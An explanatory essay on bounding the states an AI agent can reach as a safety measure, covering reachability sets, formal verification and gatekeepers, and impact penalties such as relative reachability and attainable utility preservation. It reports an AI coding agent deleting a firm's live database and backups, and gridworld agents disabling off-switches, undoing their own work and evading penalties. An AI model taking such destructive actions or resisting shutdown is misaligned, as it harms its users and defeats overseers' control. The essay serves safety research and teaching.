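# Bounding the future states an AI agent can reach as a safety measure

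## States, actions and what an agent can reach in k steps

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can get into from a given starting point. It is a technique of formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove how a system will behave. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) frame the basic problem as a yes-or-no question of whether the system can ever reach a particular state from one of its permitted starting points. If that state is an error, a "no" proves that the error never occurs.

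The same question applies to an AI agent, a program that chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, sees the result, and then chooses again. Can anyone list, before the agent runs, every situation it could produce in its next k steps? A developer with the full list could search it for disasters and take tools away from the agent until the list contained no disasters.

Nobody can yet list, in general, the states that an agent built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can reach in k steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of such agents, and finds no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's plan across a whole task. It rates runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's behaviour while it acts, as the most mature way of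 enforcing safety, but the guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons (the horizon is the number of steps ahead that an analysis covers, here k). In a small world with known rules, though, anyone can list the reachable states with pencil and paper.

### States, actions and policies

A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment, meaning that someone who knows the state and the agent's next action could not predict what follows any better by also knowing the earlier history. If a server erases files two days after a request, the state has to include the pending request and the time left on it. The state can also include things the agent cannot observe. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot that cannot tell two locations apart, even though they are different states.

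An action is anything the agent can choose to do in a single step. For LLM agents, Dantas and colleagues count calls to software tools, delegation of sub-tasks and physical movements as actions. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. It may be random or deterministic, and it may depend on the present state alone or on everything that has happened so far. The rule can be a trained neural network. Akintunde and colleagues work with one for keeping a pendulum upright, where the state is the pendulum's angle and speed of rotation and the action is a twisting force.

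A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, including an initial state; a set of actions; and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states. In an introductory example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot moves about a grid of six squares. If it chooses to go east from one particular square, it moves east with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. Whether the robot chooses that move is determined by its policy, which is not part of the MDP. An MDP is one kind of world model, a mathematical description of how actions and outside events change the state.

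### The k-step reachable set

The k-step reachable set contains all the states that the agent could be in after k steps, under some choice of actions. One builds it up a step at a time. Write s₀ for the present state and R(i) for the set after i steps. Then:

R(0) = {s₀}

R(i + 1) = R(i), plus every state that some action can produce, with probability above zero, from some state in R(i)

This rule gives the states reachable *within* k steps, rather than in exactly k steps, because it adds states and never removes any. The two sets are the same if the agent can choose to do nothing and leave the world as it is, because it can then reach a state early and wait.

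The recursion does not depend on the agent's policy. It follows every action from every state, including actions that no sensible agent would take, so no policy, however well or badly trained, can reach a state outside R(k) in k steps. This also holds for an agent with a poor view of its surroundings, because it has fewer policies to choose from than an agent that sees everything and so cannot reach any state that the better-informed agent could not.

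Take an agent that looks after files on a server. Three on/off facts make up the state: whether the data is live, whether a backup is present, and whether the agent has sent a notice (to customers, say). The agent has five actions:

- do nothing;
- delete the data;
- delete the backup;
- restore the data, which works only if the backup exists;
- send the notice, which nothing can undo.

An action with nothing to act on, such as deleting a backup that is already gone, leaves the state unchanged. At the start, the data is live, the backup is present and the notice is unsent. A state is harmful if both the live data and the backup are gone.

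| Data | Backup | Notice | First reachable at | A shortest route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| live | present | unsent | k = 0 | (the start) |
| gone | present | unsent | k = 1 | delete data |
| live | gone | unsent | k = 1 | delete backup |
| live | present | sent | k = 1 | send notice |
| gone | gone | unsent | k = 2 (harmful) | delete data, delete backup |
| gone | present | sent | k = 2 | delete data, send notice |
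| live | gone | sent | k = 2 | delete backup, send notice |
| gone | gone | sent | k = 3 (harmful) | delete data, delete backup, send notice |

The reachable sets for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 have 1, 4, 7 and 8 states. At the first step, doing nothing and restoring the data both leave the agent in its starting state, so the five actions add only three states. Three on/off facts allow only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so the set stops growing at k = 3.

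The agent can first reach a harmful state at k = 2, by deleting the data and the backup in either order. No action on the list creates a new backup, so deleting the backup is irreversible. Restoring the data requires a backup, so the agent can undo that deletion only while the backup exists, and it can't leave a harmful state once it has reached one.

A case from April 2026 came close to this set-up. PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database and backups to an AI coding agent, according to its founder, Jer Crane, in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted both with a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. In the table's terms, one action removed both copies, so the harmful state was at k = 1.

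Railway's own rules contributed a good deal to that. A person who deletes a project on Railway's dashboard has to confirm the deletion and can undo it within 48 hours, Abdelwahab explained on the provider's blog. The agent had instead used the API, the interface meant for programs, where the same kind of deletion ran immediately, "with no way to undo it", according to Railway's statement quoted in Tom's Hardware. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, which reduces what an agent can reach in the next few minutes without requiring any change to the agent.

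The case shows two ways to model a system wrongly. Someone who had learned the rules from the dashboard would have left immediate, permanent deletion out of the model and computed a reachable set that wrongly looked safe. Crane made the opposite error and underestimated what could be recovered. PocketOS was rebuilding its records from payment and calendar data when Railway, which also keeps disaster backups, restored the database. A reachable set is only as accurate as the model used to compute it.

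A table can hold all the states of a system that has only eight. When a system has too many states to list, analysts often either work backwards from the harmful states or settle for an over-approximation, which is a set that certainly contains every reachable state and may contain others.

### How likely, at worst

A reachable set doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-million accident from a certainty, but the bounded reachability probability does. For a given policy, a set T of target states and a horizon k, it is the probability that a run from state s enters T within k steps. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, defines it this way and then takes the minimum and maximum over policies. When T contains the harmful states, the maximum is an upper bound on the probability of entering them within k steps under any policy, and one minus the maximum is the worst-case probability of staying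 safe.

The calculation is again a recursion. Let V(s, i) be the highest probability, over all policies, of entering T from s within i steps.

V(s, i) = 1 if s is in T

V(s, 0) = 0 if s is not in T

V(s, i) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, i − 1) otherwise, where the sum runs over all next states s′

In the last line, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For each available action, one averages the values of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and then keeps the best average. This method is called value iteration, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) traces it to the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1957. A finite number of rounds is enough for a horizon of k, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues note, whereas the values only approach the true answer when the number of steps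 is unlimited.

Suppose, for this calculation, that each deletion on the file server fails one time in ten and leaves the state as it was. The reachable sets stay the same. With one copy and one step left, the highest chance of losing everything is 0.9. With both copies and two steps left, both deletions have to work, so the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With both copies and three steps left, the first deletion either works, leaving two attempts at the second copy (0.99), or fails, leaving the two-step problem (0.81). The chance is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.972.

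Cano Córdoba's maximum "over all policies" covers only policies that depend on the present state alone. For a fixed horizon this class is too small, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. For example, suppose an agent has one copy left to delete and two ways to try. An ordinary request works 30% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. A forced request works 40% of the time and otherwise locks the agent out for good. Forcing is better with one step left, but with two steps left the most destructive plan is to try an ordinary request first and then a forced one, which succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. A policy that must treat both attempts the same way does no better than two ordinary requests, which succeed with probability 0.51. A safety bound computed over the smaller class would therefore understate the danger. The recursion above avoids this problem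 because V includes the step count. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also adds a step counter to its bounds for step-limited problems.

Fixing a single policy removes the "max" from the recursion, since no choice remains, and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model in which each state leads to the next by chance alone. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) defines the step-bounded optimum as the highest or lowest probability across the Markov chains that the policies induce. The policy can even be an LLM. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers turned each state into a prompt, read an action off the model's reply, built the Markov chain piece by piece and passed it to Storm, a program that computes such probabilities. Most of the running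 time was spent querying the LLM.

If the world is also deterministic, a fixed, deterministic policy leads to just one state after k steps. Akintunde and colleagues calculate this state for their pendulum under a trivial policy that always applies a force of 0.5. Starting upright with a slight initial rotation, the pendulum reaches an angle of about 0.026 radians and a speed of about 0.34 after three steps. This single state is much smaller than the set of states the pendulum could reach under any force, and the result holds only for that policy.

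### Possible and forced outcomes

So far, only the agent has made decisions. Now suppose an administrator shares the file server and, after each of the agent's actions, may recreate one missing copy from the surviving one. Both copies can still be lost if the agent deletes the data, the administrator does nothing, and the agent then deletes the backup. But the agent cannot force this outcome, because an administrator who immediately restores every deleted copy will always have one left.

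Logics of strategic ability have separate notation for the claim that some path reaches a goal and the claim that a group of agents can guarantee reaching it. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) describes how alternating-time temporal logic replaces "there is some path on which" with a statement that a named group of agents has a joint strategy for reaching its goal, whatever strategies the others choose. Kwiatkowska and colleagues combine this with probability. One of their examples is the claim that a human controller can, with probability at least 0.6, get a robot to its target without a crash, whatever the robot does.

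The recursion treats the other party's turns differently depending on the question. It also takes the maximum on those turns to find whether harm is possible, as if the administrator were an accomplice, and the minimum to find whether the agent can force it, as if the administrator were an opponent. A modeller with good records might instead treat the administrator's response as random, with a nine in ten chance of repairing a deletion. If the agent takes two actions, the probability of losing both copies is 1 with the maximum, 0 with the minimum and 0.1 with the random response.

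When the k-step reachable set accounts for other people's choices as well as the agent's, it contains the outcomes that are possible within k steps. If a harmful state is outside this set, it cannot be reached in that time even if everyone else behaves as badly as the model allows. A proof that the agent cannot force the harm is a weaker guarantee, because it relies on someone being there to prevent it.

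There are four main views on how to turn these ideas into a safety measure. The first is that developers should prove, before an agent runs, that it cannot reach a harmful state. The second is that the agent should be penalized whenever it makes a previously reachable state hard or impossible to reach. The third is that developers should measure how many options the agent has and treat a large number as a sign of power that needs limiting. The fourth is that they should restrict what the agent may access, without trying to predict states.

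## The case for proving that harmful states are out of reach

The argument for proof starts from the limits of testing. A tester gives an AI model a finite list of prompts and reads the answers. A dangerous answer is definite evidence of a problem, but Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, that a developer who finds none still knows very little about prompts that weren't on the list. Users also build programs that call a model repeatedly, which multiplies the situations a tester would have to foresee. Hiring skilled attackers helps, but they can't try everything either. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation before release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day.

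A proof that no sequence of k actions leads from the present state to a harmful one covers every sequence of that length, including those nobody thought to list.

A proof also doesn't depend on what the agent wants. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Proofs can be extremely hard to find, but they are easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the MetaMath proof language that takes 300 lines of Python. People can therefore let an AI they don't trust search for a proof, provided that it doesn't also write the checker, because the checker will reject any false proof the AI submits.

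Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, the system must be able to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find out how. Their argument rests on the finite number of states in a computer and on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They are right about finite systems that the axioms describe completely. The theorem is hardly needed there, because a search through all the states ends with either a route to harm or a proof that there is none. The argument is weaker when the axioms describe the system only in part, because a missing proof then means that the description allows a violation, which the real system may not. For example, PocketOS's data turned out to be recoverable, though nobody could have proved that from Crane's understanding of Railway.

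### Forwards from the start, backwards from the harm

Forward analysis runs the recursion for R(k) and checks for harmful states after each round. On the file server, R(1) contains no harmful state, which proves that the agent can't lose all the data in one step. R(2) contains one, so no proof of safety exists for two steps, and the analysis gives the two deletions as a counterexample.

Suppose the developer now removes the agent's ability to delete the backup and repeats the calculation. The reachable sets for k = 0, 1 and 2 then have 1, 3 and 4 states, all of which include a backup, and a third step adds no new states. Once a step adds none, no later step can, so the agent can't lose all the data in any number of steps.

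Backward analysis starts from the set of harmful states, H, and finds the backward reachable set B(i), which contains all states from which the agent could enter H within i steps.

B(0) = H

B(i + 1) = B(i), plus every state from which some action can lead, with probability above zero, into B(i)

With the agent's original five actions, the calculation goes like this:

| Steps back | States that join the set | Size of the set |
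| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | both copies gone, notice sent or unsent | 2 |
| 1 | exactly one copy left, notice sent or unsent | 6 |
| 2 | both copies present, notice sent or unsent | 8 |

The backward calculation reaches the starting state after two steps, which agrees with the forward analysis. It also records how many steps every other state is from disaster, so an operator who finds the server in an unexpected state can look up how close the agent is to causing it. Forward analysis would have to start again from the new state. But a single forward calculation can be used to check any number of different harms, while the backward calculation has to be repeated for each new H.

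If the agent can't delete the backup, the backward set stops growing after one step, when it contains the four states that have no backup. The other four states are the same ones that the forward analysis found reachable.

### Sets that are larger than the truth

The state of a drone includes its position and speed, which can take infinitely many values, so no one can list its reachable states. For general nonlinear systems the exact question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. Analysts compute an over-approximation instead. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the usual scheme for a physical system under the control of a neural network:

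1. Start with a set that contains every state the system might be in at the outset, since sensors are never exact.
2. Compute a set that certainly contains every command the network could give from any of those states.
3. Compute a set that certainly contains every state the system could pass through under those commands before the network's next decision, and add it to the result.
4. Take a set that certainly contains every state at the end of that interval, and go back to the second step.

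An analysis is *sound* if the set of states it computes, R⁺, includes every state in the true reachable set, R. R⁺ may also include states the agent can't reach. If R⁺ contains no harmful state, neither does R, which proves safety. If R⁺ does contain a harmful state, the analysis proves neither safety nor danger, because that state may not be in R. Testing, by contrast, visits only reachable states, so a single run that ends in harm proves danger, but even a million harmless runs don't prove safety.

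An analysis of the file server can produce a false alarm of this kind if the analyst tracks the three facts separately to save effort. After one step, the data may be live or gone, the backup may be present or gone, and the notice may be sent or unsent. Those lists allow all eight combinations, including the two harmful ones, which the agent can't reach in one step. The separate lists don't record that a single action can't delete both copies. The same crude method still proves safety for any number of steps if the agent can't delete the backup, because the backup's list then contains only "present".

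Tools for physical systems can also lose the connections between variables. According to Wang and colleagues, methods that track only the range of each set can accumulate large errors when the dynamics are nonlinear or the initial set is large. POLAR-Express uses Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error, to track how each later state depends on the initial one. In their tests, it gave tighter sets than six other tools on systems with up to 12 state variables. A computer network has vastly more variables, and the computation needed to cover them is a serious problem for this view.

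Analysts can over-approximate probabilities too. Dalrymple has suggested using interval abstractions of Markov decision processes, in which the analyst divides an infinite state space into a finite number of cells and treats each cell as one state. The chance of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system is, so the model records a lowest and a highest value. The recursion for V then assumes the worst values that the intervals allow. If each deletion on the file server works with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, depending on how busy the server is, the chance of losing both copies in two steps is at most 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Smaller cells give narrower intervals and a tighter bound but require more computing. Dalrymple argues that the bound is sound whatever the size of the cells. If it is too loose to justify using a policy, the developer loses a product,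 but the policy causes no accident because it stays in the laboratory.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* turns this style of reasoning into a general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The framework has three components. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets the modeller leave open what nobody knows. The safety specification assigns each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of staying out of H for k steps. The verifier computes or bounds that value. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the value falls within a range that society has agreed to accept.

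For each component, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible approaches by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Component | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, open to testing against human-made ones; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: verified abstractions of the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
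| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: the opinion of human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with learned components for human concepts; 5: AI-written parts, all audited by people | 6: comprehensive hand-written rules; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: tests that are ad hoc, then standardised, then partly random; 4–5: automated hunting for failures, first from outside and then using the system's internals | 6–7: methods that would cover every input if they ran for ever | 8: the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

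A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, in their judgement. A single system can mix levels, for example with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The model can include a set of ways those people might behave instead of predicting their behaviour exactly, but the verifier then has to check every one. The shared file server example did this by taking the maximum over the administrator's choices.

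Some specifications are much easier to write than others. Dalrymple and colleagues' easier examples include requiring that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials and that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. They admit that "never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple sketches one general form, which bounds the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt had the AI done nothing, though someone must still define "injured".

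A successful proof shows that, in world model M, no policy can take the agent from a starting state in X₀ to a harmful state in H within k steps. A weaker version covers only one named policy, and a probabilistic version shows that the probability of reaching H within k steps is at most p. The proof doesn't cover events that M leaves out, harms that aren't in H, starting states outside X₀, or anything that happens after step k.

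Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets an n-step specification will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. This bound is reliable only if ε is accurate, and ε has to come from experience rather than proof.

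Such an analysis gives a yes, a no or a probability, none of which measures how powerful the agent is. Suppose the developer gives the file agent, which still can't delete backups, a bank account and permission to hire contractors. The agent can now do far more than before, but if none of this gives it a way to reach the backup, the answer is still that it can't lose all the data. Probabilities have the same limitation. The 0.81 calculated earlier is the chance of one particular disaster under the most destructive policy, and doesn't measure what else the agent could do.

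### The gatekeeper

A proof about every possible policy is often too much to ask, since an agent with useful tools can usually do some damage with them. Dalrymple's answer is to put what he calls a gatekeeper between the agent and the world. AI systems help human experts to write the world model and the specification, which people then audit. Other AI systems search for proof certificates, records that let a simple and trusted program confirm a claim without repeating the search. The agent may be a neural network that is certified once, before deployment, or it may run alongside a verifier fast enough to check each decision. In the second case a single decision goes as follows:

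1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The verifier uses the world model to work out what could follow, up to the horizon.
3. If the consequences meet the specification, the action runs.
4. If they don't, or if the verifier can't establish that they do, a backup policy takes over. It performs the task less well but comes with stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

Meanwhile, a monitor compares incoming data with what the model allows. A mismatch means the proofs may no longer apply, and this too can trigger the backup.

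Switching the agent off isn't always a safe fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody should disable in the middle of a journey. The fallback has to bring the system to a safe state, so the gatekeeper must check both that the next state isn't harmful and that the fallback could keep the system out of harm from there on. Suppose the fallback on the file server is to do nothing, and the agent proposes to delete the backup. The next state isn't harmful, because the live data remains. If disks can't fail by themselves, the gatekeeper can allow the deletion, because it can still refuse any later request to delete the live data. If a disk can fail by itself, doing nothing is no longer safe once the backup is gone, so the gatekeeper has to refuse to let the agent delete the backup.

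The developer can also license the agent for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each proof then has to cover a shorter time.

I find it helpful here to separate two jobs that the agent's intelligence could do. -->

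## The case for penalising lost options

Proving that an agent cannot reach harmful states requires a definition of harm. The definition for the file server took one line, but a household robot, or an agent with access to a company's computers, can do damage in more ways than anyone will think to list. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room and an agent that needlessly deletes files while removing a computer virus. Researchers use the term "side effect" for this kind of damage, which the developer neither asked for nor ruled out.

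Supporters of the second view would penalise the agent for closing off any possibility. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase or sell it, so a robot penalised for lost possibilities has a reason to go round the vase, even if its developer never thought about vases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of safety problems, argues that the world is already fairly well arranged for people, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

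Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which the developer writes a reward function that scores each step, and the agent learns a policy that earns a high total. The charge is subtracted from the score:

total reward = r − λ · d(s, b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible steps. A rule against making the starting state unreachable would stop a robot from making an omelette. Under a penalty, the robot can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but saving a few seconds isn't enough to justify walking through a vase.

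### Two ways to measure the loss

Both measures start from how easily the agent can get from one state, x, to another, y:

Reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps a policy takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, distance doesn't matter, and Reach(x, y) is the highest probability of ever getting to y.

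The simpler measure is *unreachability*, which depends only on how hard it is to get to the baseline state:

d(s, b) = 1 − Reach(s, b)

It hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Breaking one vase then costs as much as breaking a hundred, and a robot that has cracked its first egg could set fire to the kitchen at no extra charge. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault insensitivity to magnitude, and they designed *relative reachability* to avoid it:

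d(s, b) = (1 / |S|) · Σ max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. Each term measures how much harder x is to reach from the agent's actual state than from the baseline, counting any improvement as zero. Dividing the sum by |S| gives the average.

### Choosing a baseline

If the baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent is penalised for every departure from that state, including changes it didn't cause. This gives it a reason to stop other people from changing things, a fault called interference. For example, if someone is about to eat a meal, the agent can keep more options open by taking the food away.

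The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The meal would have disappeared anyway, so the agent no longer gains by saving it. But this baseline creates a new problem called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work to avoid a penalty. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off a conveyor belt and break. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase is intact. It can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

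Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. It compares the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The agent is penalised for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and has nothing to gain by undoing it.

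This baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls, it would fall anyway. Inaction rollouts address this by simulating both branches into the future, with the agent doing nothing in either, and comparing what happens.

### Four small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, simple games on a small board of squares. They included a third measure, attainable utility, which is explained in the next part of this section. They also tried two versions of the penalty, one for losses only and one for both losses and gains.

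| World | Task | Unwanted behaviour | Combinations that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi | Reach a goal square near a belt that is carrying a dish to a diner | Taking the dish off the belt | Starting state with relative reachability or attainable utility |
| Vase | Take a vase off a belt before it breaks | Putting it back afterwards | Inaction with discounted unreachability, discounted relative reachability, or any measure that charges for gains |
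| Box | Reach a goal behind a box | Pushing the box into a corner, where it is stuck | Unreachability with every baseline |
| Off-switch | Reach a goal before a switch ends the game | Disabling the switch | Inaction with relative reachability or attainable utility, if only losses count |

There are no results for the stepwise baseline in the off-switch world, because the method for calculating rollouts didn't work there. In the other three worlds, relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed every test. So did undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline, when it counted only losses. That measure doesn't penalise moving a vase off a belt, because the move is reversible, so the agent has nothing to offset.

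On a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 is ideal, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so those two worlds mainly test whether a penalty makes a well-behaved agent worse. Box was the only world where the penalty had a fault to correct, because the unpenalised agent scored 0 there. The unreachability penalty passed Sushi merely because the starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

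The tests also favoured the penalties because the researchers tuned each one using a score hidden from the agent. They tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that produced the best behaviour according to that score. A developer who had such a score for the real world would have little need for the penalty.

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had changed their minds about the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and closing it doesn't cancel the earlier one. The ordinary inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed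 at home.

Their new method rewards the agent for being able to do a randomly chosen future task, such as reaching a particular state. An imaginary second agent, which has done nothing so far, attempts the same task, and the real agent gets credit only up to what the second could achieve. If the real agent needs n steps and the second needs m, the credit is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. In a world without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

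An exact version avoided both interference and side effects in every world where it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that estimated the values handled that puzzle and left an average of 1.04 side effects per game, compared with 3 for an agent without the penalty.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that neither baseline is good enough. An agent should undo changes that were only a means to its task, like opening the door, but keep those that were the purpose of the task, like rescuing the vase, and neither baseline separates the two. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, as the earlier example of the self-driving car showed. Krakovna and colleagues had noted in their first paper that on a winding road the default is always a crash, so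 a robot driver gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. *Stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* raises the further objection that an agent under the stepwise baseline could escape its penalty by building a second agent to act for it.

### From states to goals

Relative reachability treats every state as equally worth keeping. Turner and colleagues ask instead how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary reward functions. For auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest total reward, after discounting, that the agent could earn on that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. This is the goal's attainable utility. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is:

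Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the real task. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units used for the auxiliary goals. The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP).

Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, it also applies when an action makes the agent *better* at the auxiliary goals. This gives the agent a reason not to prevent its own shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing if it does nothing, but a great deal if it disables the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. Penalising gains also discourages the agent from acquiring power, the main concern of the third view, but it can discourage useful improvements too.

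Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility in which each state has its own auxiliary goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. The agent can collect each reward only once, and only losses count towards the penalty. Calculating relative reachability exactly means comparing every state with every other, whereas attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs one set of values for each goal.

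Turner and colleagues argue that the developer doesn't have to know which goals matter. Spilt paint gets in the way of many plans for a factory floor, so an agent that protects its ability to carry out arbitrary plans will probably also protect its ability to carry out the right one. They tested this by giving each auxiliary goal random values. Their standard setting used 30 such goals, but five were enough. They would have expected to need an enormous number if the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another.

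The tests used five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the results for the full method and for versions with one part changed:

| Version | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
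| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Turner tested relative reachability with the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, and it failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner blames those two choices rather than the measure itself, and expects it to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses. The off-switch result seems to depend on fine details. In Turner's experiment, an agent using AUP with the starting-state baseline disabled the switch, but in Krakovna and colleagues' version, no agent with that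 baseline did so under any of the penalties.

The version without rollouts failed because its penalty for escaping shutdown was too small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, its attainable utility is 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so its attainable utility is 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1. A rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing ends in shutdown, and comparing with that outcome gives a penalty of about 250.

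### SafeLife

The next test had billions of states, compared with dozens in a gridworld. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid creating and destroying cells, and can upset a pattern just by walking up to it. Its task involves cells of some colours, but not green ones. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

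In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single auxiliary goal that nobody designed. They let an agent act randomly, trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and used that number as the goal. They then compared agents trained by the same algorithm with and without the AUP penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalised agent |
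| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns (easy) | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Avoiding side effects thus didn't always reduce reward, but the results are uneven. A cruder method, which penalised any cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but also earned less reward. In the fourth, where the grid changes constantly whatever the agent does, it usually earned no reward. The researchers also evaluated the agents on the same levels they had trained on, which makes the test easier.

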